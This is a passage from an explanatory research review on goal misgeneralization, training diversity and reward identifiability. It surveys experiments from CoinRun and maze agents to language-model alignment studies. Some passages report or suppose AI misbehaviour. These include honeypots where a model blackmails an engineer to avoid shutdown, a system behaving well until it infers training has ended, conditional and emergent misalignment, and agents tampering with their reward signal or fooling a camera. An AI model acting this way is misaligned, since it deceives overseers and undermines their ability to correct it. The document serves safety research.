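The theorems still hold here because they bound the error on the distribution that supplied the fresh examples, where all these sums are equally accurate. Zhang, Lee and colleagues allow the inputs to differ between tasks, but not between a task's fresh examples and its later use, so no bound applies once the cheese moves. Training on the corner tasks has also taught the learner to measure the distance to the corner, which makes that proxy goal easier to express.

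Diversity does reduce the number of examples needed to determine the weights. Once the learner has the features, only two weights are unknown, and the 200 pictures fix their sum. One more accurately labelled picture, with the cheese and the corner at different distances, determines both. A learner starting from 100 raw measurements would generally need about 100 independent examples. The designer must still supply the extra picture, and the learner must fit it exactly. Training to minimize average error may not achieve that, since the picture is only one of 201.

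## Do trained networks respond to diversity as the theory predicts?

Experiments can test two predictions of the theory. The first is that no amount of variety should rule out either of two goals if both still earn the same return in training. The second is that variety should rule out the wrong goal once pursuing it earns less return than the right one and the shortfall is larger than training tolerates. Experiments also provide nearly all the evidence on which goal a network adopts when both earn the same return.

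### Many levels, one coin position

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

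The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always in the same position relative to the end, so adding more of these levels could not have ruled out the goal "run to the end". Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of actions and fail at everything on new levels, while training on varied levels makes an agent skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal.

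They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further. At 2 percent, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2 percent of the available return, so training in CoinRun apparently reached an average return less than 2 percent below the best possible. The 2 percent share is in line with the 1 to 10 percent that domain randomization needed in the three grid worlds.

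Even if a large share of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, agents can still learn the proxy if following it reduces the return only slightly in each of those levels. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner of a maze and varied the region's size. In a 5-by-5 region, the cheese is in the corner cell only about one time in 25. Yet the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse can run to the corner first and then look for the cheese nearby. With γ = 0.999, an eight-step detour reduces the return by less than 1 percent, while missing a coin loses all of it.

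"Run to the end" also only approximately describes what the CoinRun agents learned. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them. The training method also uses a critic, a part of the model that predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot in front of the wall. Training had not distinguished "run right" from "reach the wall" either, and the policy and the critic generalized differently.

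### Colour, shape and random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this choice in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and objects in pure colours, which cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

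They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. Most agents still reached an object quickly in this second test, so the seed alone could determine which object a capable agent pursued.

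The explanation seems to be how colour is encoded in the network's input. Each image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. A green line on a black background does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes for the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both objects.

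Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise the shape as well.

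The designer's candidate goals here were "yellow things" and "lines", but the consistent set also included "things that are bright in the red grid" and "things that are bright in the green grid". Many of the networks seem to have learned one of these brightness rules. A test level that separates colour from shape in human terms may therefore fail to separate the rules that different networks learn.

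Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A developer would need to train about 1,500 networks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 512 runs.

### How training divides the credit

Brown and Young's maze agents favoured shape over colour, and their choices between unfamiliar objects were predictable. Brown and Young explain these choices with a simple model of learning in which each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal object raises its features' values until they add up to a fixed amount. Features with higher learning rates get more of the increase.

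Suppose shape has a learning rate of 4, colour has a rate of 1 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives 80 percent of the required value to "cross" and 20 percent to "red". The agent will prefer a blue cross to a red ring, although training never required it to choose between them. If a second stage of training rewards a black cross, "cross" already supplies 80 percent of the value. "Black" gets a fifth of the remaining 20 percent, or 4 percent, compared with the 20 percent it would have got in a first stage. Brown and Young observed this pattern in their agents, where a feature shared with an earlier goal inhibited the learning of new features.

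The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. Parameters fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. However, the learning rates were estimated from the behaviour of trained agents, so the model describes the advantage of shape but doesn't explain it. Brown and Young also used only one seed for each training history, so it is unclear how much an individual agent's choices depend on the seed.

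### When variety makes the shortcut harder to learn

More levels did not help in CoinRun, but more variety can change what a network learns even if no training case distinguishes between the possible goals. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small language models on a pattern task. The model gets an example such as "tree fork fork", followed by two new words, "lamp door", and must complete the same pattern with "door". If the example were "tree fork tree", the right answer would be "lamp".

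In one version, half of the words, such as "tree", appeared only in the first role, and the other half, such as "fork", appeared only in the second. A model could then identify the pattern from the last word of the example without comparing it with the other two. This shortcut and the intended rule gave the same answers throughout training. Li and Webb distinguished the two in the test by reversing the roles of the words.

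Models with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on new problems with the usual roles but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed both tests, even when each word had only one role in training. The shortcut was still consistent with the training data, so the counting argument doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a larger vocabulary makes the shortcut harder to learn, because it requires storing a role for every word, but doesn't change the rule. In CoinRun, by contrast, the shortcut "run to the end" gets no harder to learn as the number of levels grows.

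Further training on the same data can also change the choice. Li and Webb measured how often they could switch a model's answer by replacing its internal representation of one pattern with that of the other. With 50 or 100 words and no fixed roles, this seldom worked when the models first became accurate, but the success rate rose sharply after much longer training. They attribute this to the models first using word statistics and later learning the rule. But the success rate doesn't fully match behaviour. It fell from 98 percent to nearly zero as the share of words with fixed roles rose to 100 percent, so it isn't clear how the larger-vocabulary models passed the reversed test.

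Longer training doesn't always have this effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the diversity of the texts used to train language models. Some models trained on very uniform text never learned to recall facts in unfamiliar contexts. More diverse text made recall worse at first but better after enough training.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

The small models in the word task learned from scratch, whereas a large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before a developer fine-tunes it on examples. This earlier training can determine which goal the model learns when the examples fit several equally well. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with conversations in which the model expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things, a general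 liking for American things, or no wider value.

Before fine-tuning, one copy of the model was trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations. The first went on to favor affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The results were consistent over four seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations acquired these values less strongly.

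The cheese conversations alone could not have determined which value the model learned. A designer who can't find a distinguishing case may therefore still be able to influence the outcome by explaining the intended goal in documents beforehand. But the designer has to know that goal and describe it correctly. The result also depends on how the network responds to the documents, which the theorems about environments don't guarantee.

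### How varied does safety training need to be?

Researchers at AI companies have tested whether more varied training makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model can do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats, while the honeypots gave the model tools, such as access to email. The goals "behave well in chats" and "behave well" therefore fit that training equally well.

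Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to some of the training chats but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the request, the models improved faster on the honeypots. They call the difference small but significant in their results and substantial in their introduction. As with the moved coin, the new training cases varied something that had been constant in the earlier training and was different in the test.

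However, adding many cases that closely resembled the test had surprisingly little effect by itself. The table compares fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
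| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row represents about 10,000 transcripts, all of which show the intended behaviour. A learner that discarded goals contradicted by its data would need far fewer. The counting arguments treat a case as a situation paired with a correct action, but the answers in the lower rows also explain why the action is right. The explanations seem to matter more than the number of cases. The advice data led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests than the honeypot data did, although in the advice data users, rather than the model, faced the dilemmas.

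In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that training in a single domain can also generalize widely. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. When the conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, the model outperformed an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and its losses on three. When the conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

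Health conversations are consistent with both "be truthful about health" and "be truthful", and the model learned the broader goal. This doesn't contradict the results on task diversity, because those concern features a learner must acquire from its training tasks, and a large language model probably already represents truthfulness in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved on a test of deceptive tool use without any training on good behaviour with tools, whereas Claude 4's good behaviour in chats did not fully extend to situations with tools. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't tell from them why training produced the broader goal in one case and not in the other.

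Other results on variety are mixed. *SIGMA* (2026) generated training tasks from a fixed set of starting scenarios. Training on one task per scenario reduced misaligned behaviour from 79.1 to 9.8 percent, and using up to eight improved alignment further. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which flag misbehaviour in conversations. More diverse training data consistently helped them detect scheming, but in other settings it made no difference or made them worse.

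### Good behaviour with exceptions

Adding good examples can also narrow the scope of a harmful rule without removing it. Language models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing good examples into the bad data prevents this.

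GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20 percent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a user felt bored on a fishing trip, however, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under standard questioning, but 22 percent of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as Python code. Other models, trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, could also pass the standard questions but misbehave when a question contained cues from the code data. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues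 (2025) had already found such context-dependent misbehaviour in a model after training on human feedback.

The theory predicts part of this result. Helpful conversations rule out "misbehave everywhere", but they are consistent with "misbehave when the context resembles the code data", just as ordinary photographs are consistent with a predictor that ignores the lamp only near its training data. To fit the insecure code, a model must make some exception to good behaviour, but the data don't determine how wide that exception is. The models learned a wider one than necessary, since none of the training examples involved a harmful answer to a personal question.

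### Which goal, and after how many cases?

A value's meaning gives little indication of which other values will change when a model is trained on it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four base models, each on one of 49 values, and measured how this affected the models' adherence to 66 values. They then tried to predict the effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the values had a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was 0.89 for any measure that doesn't distinguish the value trained on from the value affected.

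These similarities were much the same across base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The pattern is therefore less arbitrary than the choice of colour grid in the small maze agents, perhaps because large models learn from similar text. But even the best predictor leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues' prediction also requires a model's activations, so a developer can't make it from the training examples and the list of candidate goals alone.

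It is also unclear why a few distinguishing cases are sometimes enough. In CoinRun, ignoring a moved coin forfeits the whole reward, the coin is easy to see, and agents already have a slight tendency to collect it. Any of these could make the intended goal easier to learn than in the mazes with a cheese region. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved but not its value or appearance, so their experiment doesn't show which of these factors made moving the coin in 2 percent of levels enough.

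## Which ambiguities can no randomization remove?

Moving the coin helped in CoinRun because the designer could build levels with the coin far from the end. For some pairs of goals, the designer can't build any level that separates them. Adding more levels then doesn't help, and the designer needs another kind of information or an extra assumption.

### A tie in every environment that can be built

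Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every environment a designer can build. An observer watching an expert in these environments is equally likely to see any given behaviour under either goal, as long as the expert chooses between equally good actions in the same way. The observer's odds between the goals therefore never change, however many observations they make. Choosing each environment based on earlier observations doesn't help either, because the expert's behaviour is uninformative in every available environment.

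Training has the same limit. A policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in all these environments also has zero regret on the intended goal there. Neither domain randomization nor regret-based training therefore rules it out, no matter what it would do in an environment the designer couldn't build.

A distribution's support is the set of environments it can produce. Randomization spreads probability over these environments but doesn't add new ones, so no number of samples can rule out a goal that ties with the intended one on every environment in the support.

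Whether two goals are tied depends on which environments the designer can build, so a better simulator can break some ties. A tie does harm only if the system later meets an environment that is outside the randomization's support and in which the two goals diverge.

### Weather that the mouse cannot change

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend on a variable the expert can't influence, such as the weather. The proof holds even if the weather affects how the mouse moves and weather patterns differ between environments. It requires only that, in each environment, tomorrow's weather depends on today's weather and nothing else.

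Suppose someone adds a bonus *g* to the mouse's reward that depends only on the weather *e*. The mouse collects the same bonuses whatever it does, so its behaviour stays the same. In terms of potential shaping, the bonus escapes notice if some function *w* of the weather satisfies

*w*(*e*) − γ Σ P(*e*′|*e*) *w*(*e*′) = *g*(*e*),

where P(*e*′|*e*) is the probability that weather *e*′ follows weather *e*. In matrix form this is (I − γP)*w* = *g*. The matrix I − γP always has an inverse, because each row of P adds up to 1 and γ is below 1. So a suitable *w* exists for every bonus *g*. It is the total discounted bonus that the mouse can expect, starting from the present weather.

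Changing the climate changes P and therefore *w*, but the bonus *g* can stay the same. For example, suppose every rainy day gives a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9. If each day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, *w* is 4.5 for sun and 5.5 for rain. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, *w* is about 3.2 for sun and 6.8 for rain. Both functions produce the same bonus, so an expert in either climate behaves as if there were no bonus. With *m* kinds of weather, the undetectable changes to the reward have at least *m* dimensions, and constant rewards account for only one of these.

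This ambiguity is harmless as long as the mouse can't change the weather. An engineer who trains a new mouse on a reward with a spurious bonus for rain gets the same policy as without the bonus. But if the new environment has a sprinkler that counts as rain, the mouse may stay by the sprinkler's switch and ignore the cheese. An observer could rule out the bonus by watching an expert that has a sprinkler, but the theorem assumes that no expert can influence the variable, so it excludes this case.

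### Good predictions from an unidentified reward

An observer can safely use the recovered reward in a new environment if every shaping term shared by the experts' environments is also a shaping term in the new one. Weather bonuses always meet this condition as long as the agent still cannot control the weather. Two experiments by Rolland and colleagues show how far such a reward can transfer.

The first is the windy grid world, where four experts were enough to find optimal policies for other wind distributions. The wind can blow in four directions. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square, the wind pushes it one square further, and the simulator draws the next wind at random. The environments differ only in how likely each wind is. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four, and a fifth made no difference.

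Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts, four, is linked to the number of wind directions, and counting the unknowns supports this. A shaping term here comes from a function *w* of the square and the wind. For two experts to share it, the average of *w* under the first wind distribution must differ from the average under the second by the same amount at every square. Four experts impose three such conditions. If their wind distributions are in general position, the only functions that satisfy all three are sums of a function of the square and a function of the wind. A fifth expert adds no new constraint because distributions over four winds can differ in only three independent ways.

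The part of the remaining ambiguity that depends on the wind is a harmless bonus for the weather. The part that depends on the square is potential shaping, which leaves optimal behavior unchanged under every wind distribution because all the experts moved through the same grid. The recovered reward could therefore fail in a grid with different walls, however many winds the experts had faced.

In the second experiment, the model of a firm's investments, the rank calculation left 248 independent ways to change the reward undetected. Random shocks to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one expert's environment and 0.04 in the other's, yet the condition for transfer held in a third environment where it was 0.6. An observer could therefore predict how the firm would invest in a far more volatile economy without knowing its reward.

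Rolland and colleagues also consider two experts who act in the same environment with different discount factors. They prove that every reward that fits both experts is safe to use with any other discount factor if at least one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that multiplying it by any of them gives the same result in either order. An action that leaves the state unchanged always meets this condition. For example, if a mouse can stand still in a maze where nothing else changes, watching a patient mouse and an impatient one is enough to predict how a mouse with any level of patience will act.

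### A date that never comes up in training

Other features could vary but stay constant throughout training. Every training run takes place before a certain day, for example, and usually without real customers or real money. The goal "fetch the cheese until that day, then run to the corner" calls for the right behaviour in every training level, so adding mazes can't exclude it. There is a goal like this for every later day and every alternative to the cheese.

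These goals fit the data, but training may not produce them. If the date never varies, nothing in the training signal links behaviour to it, and a network probably learns the rule without the exception more readily. Two things could make an exception more likely. The data may tie bad behaviour to a context, as with the language models that learned to misbehave when a question resembled the insecure code they were trained on. Or a system may already pursue another goal and be able to recognize training. Its best policy for that goal may then be to behave as intended until training ends, because misbehaving earlier could lead the designer to change the system. Such a system could use general knowledge to infer which mark shows that training has ended, even if no training examples vary that mark.

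This second route depends on whether systems can recognize tests. Since 2025, several groups have measured this in large language models. The strongest models can generally distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, but they make many errors. Some also write in their reasoning, without being asked, that they are probably in a test. These measurements show that usable marks exist, but not that a model has a goal that depends on one.

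### How far realistic tests narrow the gap

Designers can randomize marks too. If the simulator shows dates drawn at random from the next fifty years, a mouse that runs to the corner whenever the displayed date is past a certain day will fail in many levels, and training can correct it. Copying real websites, tools and requests into training removes other marks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that simulators and learned world models already let designers train in a very wide range of situations.

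Probability theory limits what remains. Let τ be the total variation distance between the situations in training and those after it, where a situation includes everything the policy observes before it acts. For any policy,

rate of misbehaviour after training ≤ rate of misbehaviour in training + τ.

This is because a rule for when to misbehave is also a test of whether training is over, and the probability that any test comes out positive can differ by at most τ between the two distributions. If an evaluator presents equal numbers of training and post-training situations, the best possible test classifies a situation correctly with probability (1 + τ)/2.

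| Accuracy of the best possible test | τ | Highest rate after training, if the rate in training is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 80.1% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Greater realism therefore reduces how often a conditional goal can take effect, but a guarantee against rare misbehaviour requires near-perfect imitation. Designers also can't measure τ directly, because they know only how well the tests they have tried perform, and a better test may exist.

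If no situation is more than *k* times as common after training as during it, misbehaviour can be at most *k* times as frequent after training. With a *k* of 20, a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 percent in training means a rate of at most 2 percent afterwards. But if some situations occur only after training, *k* is infinite and the bound does not limit misbehaviour.

Some conditions that a goal could depend on can't be produced in any simulator. For example, a goal could depend on whether the policy is shown the prime factors of a particular huge number that nobody knows how to factor. The policy can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but a designer can't present the right ones without first finding them. A more practical example is that a designer can't test what a policy does with real control of a power grid without giving it that control. A simulated grid is a substitute only if nothing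 the policy observes reveals that the grid is simulated.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs other assumptions if no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals. They cite work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert. The expert's answer provides information from environments the designer could never have built, but only if the detector treats the mark as unfamiliar. For example, a mouse that asks for help in strangely shaped mazes may not ask when only the date has changed.

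### The cheese and the camera

Randomizing marks assumes that the designer can score the new levels correctly. Suppose a camera above the maze detects when the mouse reaches the cheese and triggers the reward. The goals "reach the cheese" and "make the camera report cheese" then earn the same reward wherever the camera is right. In a level where a photograph of cheese also triggers the camera, the two goals can lead to different behavior, but the mouse still gets the reward for reaching the photograph.

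The goal of satisfying the camera therefore fits every level that the camera scores. The intended goal fits only the levels that the camera scores correctly, so a learner that discards contradicted goals would discard the intended goal after a single scoring error. Adding environments scored by the same camera leaves the two goals tied if the camera makes no errors, and favours the goal of satisfying the camera if it does.

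Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a general argument of this kind. An agent that learns its goal from a signal can't determine whether the goal is what the signal reports or the signal itself. It can test the second possibility, though. If the mouse holds the photograph in front of the lens, the reward arrives, because it physically depends on the camera, and the mouse then has evidence that controlling the camera produces the reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading.

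The argument needs several assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six. The first four lead to the incentive:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of learning more.
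- It has no strong inductive bias towards the intended outcome and against the signal.
- Testing which of the two is rewarded costs little.

The other two are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents. Cohen argues from all six that an agent of this kind would kill everyone to secure its reward, and puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35 percent.

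Critics mostly dispute the inference from a system's reward to its goal. They argue that a system may understand where its reward comes from and still want something else, since training by reward shapes behaviour without necessarily making reward the aim. A competent agent could use its observations to learn better ways of reaching its goals without changing the goals themselves. Defenders answer that if a policy uses the rewards it observes to revise what it counts as success, and then pursues success, it is pursuing reward in practice, whatever its deeper motive.

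Which side is right depends on the network's inductive bias, because the training rewards fit both goals. Networks in mazes often learn a third goal, such as reaching the corner, which is neither the intended outcome nor the signal. That counts somewhat against the prediction, though these networks are far simpler than the agents Cohen and colleagues describe. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that is evidence for the prediction. A robot gripper trained on human judgements of what a camera showed learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

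The philosopher de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals are information about value, not value itself. An agent built on this view would treat the camera's report as evidence about the cheese, but it would still need prior beliefs about what the reports are evidence of, because the reports fit both interpretations.

### Living with an unreliable signal

Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalize a similar idea in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses the reward to learn a utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, and then maximizes that utility. To remove the incentive to tamper, a constraint roughly allows the agent to take an action only if two forecasts of the reward agree, one based on how the sensor works and the other on the agent's beliefs about utility. Covering the lens with a photograph would fail this check, because the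 sensor would certainly report cheese while the agent's beliefs about utility would predict a lower reward. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering, but does have to supply sensible prior beliefs about the utility function.

Another approach makes the ambiguity harmless without resolving it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by the worst forecast among the models it finds plausible. Suppose the agent gives 70 percent probability to a model in which tampering earns 1, and 30 percent to a model in which tampering earns 0.1 because it displeases the operators. Fetching the cheese earns 0.6 in both. An agent that maximizes expected reward values tampering at 0.73 and prefers it. The pessimistic agent values tampering at 0.1 and fetches the cheese. It stays safe because it never tampers to find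 out which model is right. The protection fails if the agent isn't pessimistic enough to count the second model as plausible.

Designers can also use an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and can't come to control it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives this as the remedy for wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement. It distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the designer's objective badly. If nothing the mouse does can affect the camera, the mouse can satisfy it only by finding something that looks like cheese. That is enough if the camera is accurate, but it doesn't help if the camera mistakes photographs already in the maze for cheese.

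A second camera helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. Even then, the goal "make both cameras report cheese" fits every level. Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about five other approaches: myopia (caring only about the near future), imitation of people, quantilization (picking at random among the better actions of a trusted policy), risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning.

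### A goal or a habit?

Inverse reinforcement learning learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a reward signal, but it needs an assumption about how the expert turns a goal into behaviour. The identification theorems assume that the expert is optimal, or random in a known way, but real people have systematic biases. If a mouse visits the corner before the cheese, wherever the cheese is, it may value the corner, or it may want only the cheese and start at the corner out of habit.

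Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that every reward fits π when paired with some planner, since one planner outputs π whatever the reward. The table gives four pairs that fit a mouse that always walks straight to the cheese.

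| Reward | Planner | What a machine would do if it maximized this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Chooses the best policy | Fetch the cheese |
| Cheese is bad | Chooses the worst policy | Avoid the cheese |
| 1 for whatever the mouse actually does, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the mouse |
| Always 0 | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed habit | Anything |

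Seeing the mouse in every possible environment doesn't rule out any of these pairs. Making the layout part of the state combines all the environments into a single large one. The mouse's behaviour across them is then one policy, so the same proof applies.

An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't even limit the damage by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann take this from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of every policy's return, so any policy's regret under *R* plus its regret under −*R* equals the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns under *R*. At least one of the two regrets must then be at least half that difference. If the highest and lowest returns differ by 20, every policy risks a regret of at least 10.

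### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Short instructions also turn the policy into the planner that ignores rewards, or into the reward for doing whatever the mouse does, so these degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

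Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 bits and each of these conversions adds at most 100. Then every pair that fits the policy needs at least 9,900 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 10,100. If the pair people would consider reasonable needs 10,500, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes each degenerate pair at least 2⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as the reasonable one.

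Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair needs many extra bits because it has to specify every bias in detail. For instance, in one experiment people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A description of someone's goals and biases would therefore contain choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

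This part of the case is a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. The argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on it. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra bits, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who likes cheese from someone who dislikes it but always chooses what they like least.

The result also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the reasonable pair and make it the simplest of all, but choosing such a language would require already knowing which pair is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude these languages by requiring that the basic conversions have short programs, which seems fair for any ordinary language.

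A better reply is that we don't have to rely on simplicity alone. People judge one another's aims from behaviour and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what counts as a likely goal or a reasonable decision. Even mild assumptions exclude some candidate rewards. For example, if we assume that the mouse does better by its own reward than it would by acting at random, then it doesn't dislike cheese. But this assumption doesn't exclude the reward for doing whatever the mouse does, because the mouse is perfectly rational by that reward.

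The practical question is how accurate the assumed planner has to be. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the planner was wrong, but smaller ones when it was more realistic. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect every model of human decisions to always contain some error.

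A designer can also examine a trained network's internal computations, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't do. This might reveal whether the network computes the distance to the cheese or to the corner. The designer would still need an assumption to say which internal quantities represent a goal and which belong to the planner.

| Ambiguity | Why it survives more environments | Does it matter? | What else could remove it |
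|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the reward, or a constant added to it | It changes no decision in a process that never ends | No | Nothing is needed |
| Bonus for something the expert can't influence | Every policy collects the same bonus | Only if the new system can influence it | An expert that can influence it, or knowledge of which features the reward depends on |
| Shaping by position, when only the wind varies | All the experts move through the same grid | Only if the walls change | An expert in a grid with different walls |
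| Goal that depends on a mark of training | No training level lacks the mark | Yes, if the goal changes for the worse once the mark is gone | Levels without the mark, expert help after training, or evidence from inside the network |
| Reward signal or intended outcome | The signal itself scores every level | Yes, if the signal makes mistakes or the system can tamper with it | A more reliable independent check, or justified prior beliefs about what the signal reports |
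| Unknown rationality | A different planner can compensate for any change in the reward | Yes, since even the reversed reward fits | Assumptions about how the expert makes decisions |
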